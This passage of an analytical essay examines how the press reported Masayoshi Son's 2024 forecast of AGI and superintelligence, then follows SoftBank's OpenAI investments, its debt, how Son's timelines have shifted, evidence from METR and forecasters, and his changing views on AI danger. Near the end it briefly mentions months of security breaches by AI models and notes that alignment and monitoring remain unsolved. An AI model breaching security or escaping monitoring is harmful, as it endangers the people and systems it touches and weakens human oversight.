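Among the agencies and larger outlets, Bridge and Uranaka came closest to questioning Son's declaration. Their story, which ran widely, including in Arab News Japan and China Daily's Hong Kong edition, reminded readers of the Vision Fund's failures and of Son's unfulfilled predictions about the Internet of Things. This history helps in judging how far to trust his forecasts in general, but it doesn't bear on whether AGI was near.

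### Errors that spread from the English interpretation

CNBC relied on a live English interpretation of the speech, and other outlets then relied on CNBC. The most important error was CNBC's report that various ASI models would link up like neurons and produce AI 10,000 times smarter than any genius. Son had said that AGI systems would link up this way to produce ASI.

The change removes Son's main idea, that machines at about the level of a human genius become superintelligent by connecting. In CNBC's version, they are superintelligent before they connect, with no explanation of how they became so. Quartz repeated the mistake, as did *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024), on the business site Verdict.

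Smaller changes crept in too:

- CNBC and Robson reported that AGI would arrive earlier than Son had anticipated. By his own account, only his public forecast had changed.
- CNBC quoted him as saying of ASI that "you will see a big improvement". The transcript has no such sentence. At that point he was reminding the audience of a moving picture of a brain on his slides, so the interpreter may have misheard or improvised.
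- Son said that people would not need to change how they live if AGI was no cleverer than they are. In Quartz's paraphrase this became a doubt about whether AGI would be able to outsmart humans at all.

Son's best-known sentence reached English readers in two forms. CNBC quoted him as saying, "I think I was born to realize ASI. I am super serious about it", while Hetzner and Quartz reported that he seriously believed "the reason why Masayoshi Son was born is to make ASI come true". The second is closer to the Japanese, in which Son refers to himself by name and says once that he means it. Robson's statement that ASI had become Son's "life purpose" is a fair paraphrase, but Son used the word "mission" for SoftBank's task and said of himself only that he was born for it.

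Some reports attached calendar years to the forecast. AI News (2024) wrote that AI could be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035. In the transcript, Son gives only intervals, which imply 2027 to 2029 and about 2034. The later years may come from a slide or from rounding. Any check of the forecast would need to allow for both sets of dates, though a year's difference hardly matters for a forecast this loose.

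### Coverage in Asia and Norway

The Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn published the fullest account outside SoftBank's own, *Masayoshi Son SoftBank Shareholders Meeting Latest Speech* (2024), which gave nearly the whole speech three days after the meeting. It defined ASI as 100 to 10,000 times as intelligent as humans, though Son had only said in an aside that 100 times would do as well. The English version gave the 20 trillion yen gain as 2 trillion and the name of Wayve, the self-driving company, as "this wave".

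Another Chinese-market report, on Futu News, quoted Son telling shareholders to look for the next big thing without worrying about success or failure. That remark isn't in the transcript either, and probably comes from the telecoms subsidiary's meeting the day before.

In Korea, The Asia Business Daily's *Son Jeong-ui*, which relied on the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun, reported that Son was silent about Line Yahoo, a detail the American coverage missed. SoftBank controlled this Japanese internet company jointly with Naver of Korea. Line Yahoo had leaked personal data, and whether Naver should give up its share had become a diplomatic dispute. A shareholder suggested in writing that SoftBank buy Naver, but Son did not take the question. The Asia Business Daily also reported that he would still choose Arm over Nvidia without a second's hesitation, which helps correct the stories about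 his regret.

Digi.no's *Softbank-sjefen vil skape kunstig super-intelligens* (2024), a short Norwegian item based on The Japan Times, described a very emotional speech about robots and data centres that would cure cancer, clean the house and play with children. Son talked about cancer and cleaning, but the transcript contains nothing about playing with children. That detail may have come from the old English-language film that closed the meeting, whose words the transcript omits. The item also mentioned a plan to invest nearly $100 billion in AI, though Son gave no total.

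### The missing experts and the answer on extinction

Reuters, CNBC, Fortune, Quartz and Verdict quoted no AI researcher on whether the forecast made sense. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that most experts expected AGI to take much longer. AI News wrote that scientists did not agree on whether AGI or ASI was feasible, but neither site named a critic of Son's claim.

The same five outlets also left out Son's answer on human extinction. Quartz came closest to covering it, citing The Wall Street Journal in reporting that he thought ASI could help with disease, wars and a meteor strike. The point about wars comes from the answer in which he dismissed the fear of extinction, but Quartz didn't mention that fear.

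AI News was the only one of these outlets to discuss the dangers at any length. It compared Son's plans with those of Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had just founded with the promise that safety would always stay ahead of capability. It then mentioned job losses and the risks of creating something much more intelligent than people. It did not mention that Son had addressed the worst of those risks three days earlier, in response to a shareholder's question.

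## What Son and SoftBank have said and done since

Son did not tell the 2024 meeting who would build the AGI his forecast depended on. SoftBank made its first investment in OpenAI that autumn. By October 2026, SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into the company, about twice what it paid for Arm.

### $64.6 billion for 13% of OpenAI

SoftBank paid in stages, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) and SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026):

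| Date | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | $0.5 billion | First investment, at a valuation of $157 billion |
| April 2025 | $7.5 billion | First part of a commitment made on 31 March 2025 |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5 billion | Rest of that commitment; stake about 11% |
| Various, by February 2026 | $4.1 billion | Remainder of the total SoftBank gave |
| 1 April 2026 | $10 billion | Short-term loan |
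| 1 July 2026 | $10 billion | Short-term loan |
| 1 October 2026 | $10 billion | Bonds; stake about 13% |

Outside investors supplied another $11 billion alongside SoftBank's 2025 payments, according to TechInformed's *SoftBank closes 41b OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands*.

SoftBank invested in OpenAI late and at a high price. It invested the last $30 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, about 24 times OpenAI's valuation when SoftBank declined to invest in 2023. That money raised its stake by only two percentage points, partly because other investors were buying new shares in the same round.

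On paper, the investment is still worth about $46 billion more than SoftBank paid. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on Reuters. At that price, a 13% stake is worth about $111 billion. But SoftBank was one of the round's three main investors, so it helped to set the price, and it can't easily sell a stake that size in an unlisted company.

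SoftBank borrowed all the money for the April and July payments, as it reported in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). In September it raised $11.1 billion from high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower has a weaker credit rating. Newtalk新聞 called this the largest corporate sale of such bonds ever. According to 每经网's Chinese report on SoftBank's results, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), SoftBank used the bond money for the October instalment and had repaid the short-term loans by November.

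SoftBank also sold all its Nvidia shares in October 2025 for $5.8 billion. It had rebuilt that stake since the earlier sale Son regretted. Son later said he had cried over the 2025 sale too, and that he sold only because he needed the money for OpenAI and other projects.

### What SoftBank builds and what it finances

SoftBank's own work is mostly on the chips, data centres and robots that Son listed in 2024. It also holds a 13% stake in OpenAI, but this does not let it decide how OpenAI builds its models.

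The largest data-centre project is Stargate, which Son announced at the White House on 21 January 2025 with President Trump, Altman and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. The partners said they would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, including $100 billion immediately. Son became chairman, and SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, replied that they didn't have the money. The $500 billion was planned spending, and SoftBank did not have that sum available.

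In his June 2026 letter to investors, Son writes that SoftBank will develop a site in Ohio with 10 gigawatts of data centres and 10 gigawatts of power generation, as well as 5 gigawatts of data centres in France. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

SoftBank has gained more control over chips since the meeting. In 2025 it bought Ampere, an American designer of Arm-based server processors, for $6.5 billion. In March 2026 Arm, which had licensed its designs to other companies, announced a processor of its own. The "AGI CPU", as Arm calls it, is a data-centre chip for running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and does not itself have general intelligence. Selling chips puts Arm in competition with some of its customers.

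SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy the Swiss company ABB's robot division for $5.4 billion, and expected to complete the purchase in late 2026. Son told the 2026 AGM that SoftBank had begun making robots at a "physical AI plant", and that he thought it was the first company in the world to have robots making robots at scale. He gave no further details, according to the Reuters story *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (AsiaOne, 2026).

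In the letter, Son compares models, chips, data centres and robots to the four corners in the board game Othello, where an opponent can never flip a piece placed in a corner. The comparison fits Arm fairly well but not OpenAI, where other shareholders own 87% and a competitor can always release a better model. Son seems to recognize the problem. In November 2026, according to the Korean news agency Newspim, he said that SoftBank Group had held talks about investing in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and that not investing was his mistake.

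### Debt, turbines and "blasphemy"

SoftBank limits its borrowing by its loan-to-value ratio, which is its net debt divided by the value of its holdings. SoftBank Group says it keeps this ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% even in an emergency, and holds enough cash to repay the bonds maturing over the next two years. Even without new borrowing, the ratio rises if the holdings lose value. If SoftBank has holdings of 100 and net debt of 25, a 29% fall in the holdings brings the ratio to the 35% limit.

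A fall of that size is quite possible because the holdings depend so much on one industry. At the last funding round's price, the OpenAI stake is worth about 18 trillion yen, roughly a quarter of SoftBank's NAV, which Son put at 74 trillion yen in June 2026. If demand for AI weakened, Arm and OpenAI would probably lose value together.

SoftBank lost 1.1 trillion yen, or $7 billion, in July to September 2026, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026), a Dow Jones report. More than half of the loss, $3.7 billion, came from power equipment for American data centres. The Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank had reserved far more turbines than it could use. Goto, the chief financial officer, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment, and that this was not the time to invest aggressively.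 SoftBank's shares had more than halved since June.

When asked about an AI bubble, Son usually attacks the question. He told the 2026 AGM that such talk was "blasphemy against AI", and he has also dismissed people who raise it as "not smart enough, period" (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank's Son says calling AI a bubble is 'an insult'*). He makes a better argument in the letter, where he writes that people also doubted the internet before Amazon, Google and Microsoft reshaped whole industries.

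Son was right about the internet, but SoftBank's shares still lost more than 90% of their value after the crash of 2000. Most of his replies are about the technology, not the risk that people who finance it with debt could lose their money even if it changes the world.

Shareholders seem fairly content. They re-elected Son in June 2026 with 85.94% of the votes, up from 79.22% two years before, according to SoftBank Group's *The 46th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). The market still valued SoftBank at only half its net assets, and Son asked how long he would have to fight to convince people that the goose had done a good job. (He likes to compare SoftBank to a goose that lays golden eggs.)

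### Does "about ten years" still mean 2034?

Son has returned to the forecast at least once a year since the declaration:

| Date and venue | AGI | ASI | Implied date for ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2024, AGM | 3 to 5 years | About 10 years | About 2034 |
| 3 October 2024, SoftBank World | 2 to 3 years | Within 10 years | By 2034 |
| 29 October 2024, Riyadh | No date | 2035 | 2035 |
| 27 June 2025, AGM | No date | SoftBank to lead in ASI platforms within 10 years | By 2035 |
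| 24 June 2026, AGM | No date | "In my 70s" | 2027 to 2037 |

Son's date for ASI slipped by about a year, from 2034 to 2035, and then became vague. The slip may be only rounding. But at the 2025 AGM he still gave ten years, although a year had passed, and by then he was describing a goal for SoftBank's market position, which implies a date for ASI without quite stating one.

Son had long planned to hand over SoftBank in his sixties, but in 2026 he said he wanted to stay for another 10 to 15 years, until he is between 78 and 83. Jiji Press's *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) links the decision to his aim of achieving ASI. He now hopes to do that "in my 70s". He turns 70 in August 2027 and 80 in August 2037, so this gives him three years more than his original forecast.

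AGI has almost disappeared from Son's forecasts. At SoftBank World 2024, he shortened his estimate for its arrival to two or three years, which would mean by October 2027. At the White House in January 2025, he said it was coming "very, very soon". His 2026 letter has no date for AGI, and the term appears only in the name of Arm's chip.

In October 2026, an interviewer on a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone asked Son whether his timeline for AI 10,000 times smarter than people, possibly within ten years, had accelerated. Son replied that however one defined it, AI a thousand times smarter would certainly be very intelligent and would start to innovate, but he gave no date. The headline and introduction of 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, combine the question and his answer into a forecast of AI 1,000 times smarter within ten years. Son also said that at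 17 he had predicted it would take about 50 years for chips to become smarter than brains, and that this had proved exactly right. But in 2017 he was still giving the date as 2047, more than 70 years after he was 17.

### Forecasts that leave out superintelligence

Son's financial target is more exact. He wants SoftBank's NAV to grow from 74 trillion yen in June 2026 to 1,000 trillion in 2042, which requires growth of about 18% a year for 16 years. By the letter's figures, NAV grew faster over the previous 16 years, at about 22% a year. However, the June 2026 figure makes that past growth look higher because Son measured it close to the peak of SoftBank's share price.

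At SoftBank World on 14 July 2026, Son said AI would need investment of $5 trillion a year by 2040. In Riyadh in 2024, he had put the total cost of reaching ASI at $9 trillion. AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026) reports that he called the new figure a rounding error if AI revenue made up 20% of the world economy, but did not explain either number. He later put that 20% at $46 trillion, as 卜 reports in *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告：超级智能可能“极其危险”*. An annual investment of $5 trillion would be about 11% of that revenue, which may be good business but is too much to call a rounding error.

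The same figures imply that the world economy will grow from about $120 trillion now to $230 trillion in 2040. That is between 4% and 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is about normal. This is a strange forecast from someone who expects a machine 10,000 times as intelligent as a person by the middle of the 2030s. Either ASI would add very little to growth in its first five years or, more likely, Son did not include it in the calculation.

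Son also said AI data centres would need three terawatts of power by 2040, which AsiaOne gives as 1.8 times current global consumption. But the world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3.4 terawatts, so three terawatts would be slightly less than today's total. Reaching three terawatts would still take 300 sites the size of the one in Ohio.

### What the present evidence can test

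Son's June 2024 window for AGI opens in June 2027. The best evidence that he could be right comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models by November 2026.

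If that pace held, horizons would be around 100 hours when Son's window opens and 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, when it closes in June 2029. A model with a 10,000-hour horizon would fit many people's idea of AGI, at least for software.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

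The two findings conflict less than they seem to. METR tests mostly software, where progress is fast and computers can check many of the answers, while a single hard-to-automate occupation is enough to delay the institute's milestone. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, so METR's horizons had time to double once or twice before the November report. Son's standard for AGI, a machine equal to one human genius, is vague. His window looks reasonable if he means a machine that does most intellectual work at a computer very well, and early if he means one that does all of it.

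Neither source provides a way to test the figure of 10,000. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so its scale can't include a problem that no person could solve. Even after a 10,000-fold increase from one hour, a model would succeed half the time at tasks that take one skilled person five years, which isn't what Son means by ASI. The institute's question covers whether AI passes a human standard, but not how far beyond it AI would go.

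Son's dates for AI going from 10 to 10,000 times as intelligent as a genius imply a doubling every six to eight months. METR's doubling time is about half that, but it measures how long models can work, and a model that can work for twice as long isn't twice as intelligent. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show that Son is being cautious.

### From a kind machine to a "super dangerous" one

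Son's views on the dangers of ASI have changed since he told the 2024 meeting that it would protect people. In his June 2026 letter, he writes that ASI "cannot just be high intelligence" and must operate "in harmony with human reason and morality". He had previously predicted that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good, but this requirement implies that it might not be. That brings him closer to Bostrom's view that a machine can be intelligent without having good aims.

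He does not explain how SoftBank or OpenAI would meet the requirement. He also tries to make it part of the definition, writing that ASI "must not be defined by cognitive capability alone". A brilliant but hostile machine would not count as ASI under that definition, but it would be just as dangerous.

The letter describes ASI as "a tool, a colleague, and a partner in our evolution". Son's remarks at SoftBank World three weeks later are hard to reconcile with the word "tool". He said, "The age when humans are the highest life form on earth will end," and added that this would happen for better or worse and that nobody could stop it.

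On 4 October 2026, at an event in Kyoto, Son said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control the threat. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the warning was uncharacteristic and came after months of security breaches by AI models. Though unusual in tone, it was much like his atomic-bomb warning to the 2023 AGM, and he was again mainly worried about who would control the technology. 卜 reports that he went a little further, saying that powerful models threatened people more than human conflict did.

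Son argued against slowing down in the Blackstone interview, which nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarized nine days after the Kyoto speech. The interviewer told him that OpenAI itself had said the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed. Son replied that technical progress was the solution, giving the example of cyberattacks, which people would need technology to resist. He also said developers must teach AI agents what is wrong and make them good-hearted, and he repeated his 2023 comparison with traffic rules, this time citing red lights and drunk driving.

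The point about cyberattacks is good, since defenders with weak models would do badly against attackers with strong ones. It supports giving defenders the best models available, but it doesn't show that everyone is safer if the best models improve as fast as possible. The comparison with cars, which had included speed limits in Son's 2023 version, is weaker. Societies wrote many of their traffic rules after accidents had shown what was needed, and they could wait because no single crash threatened everyone.
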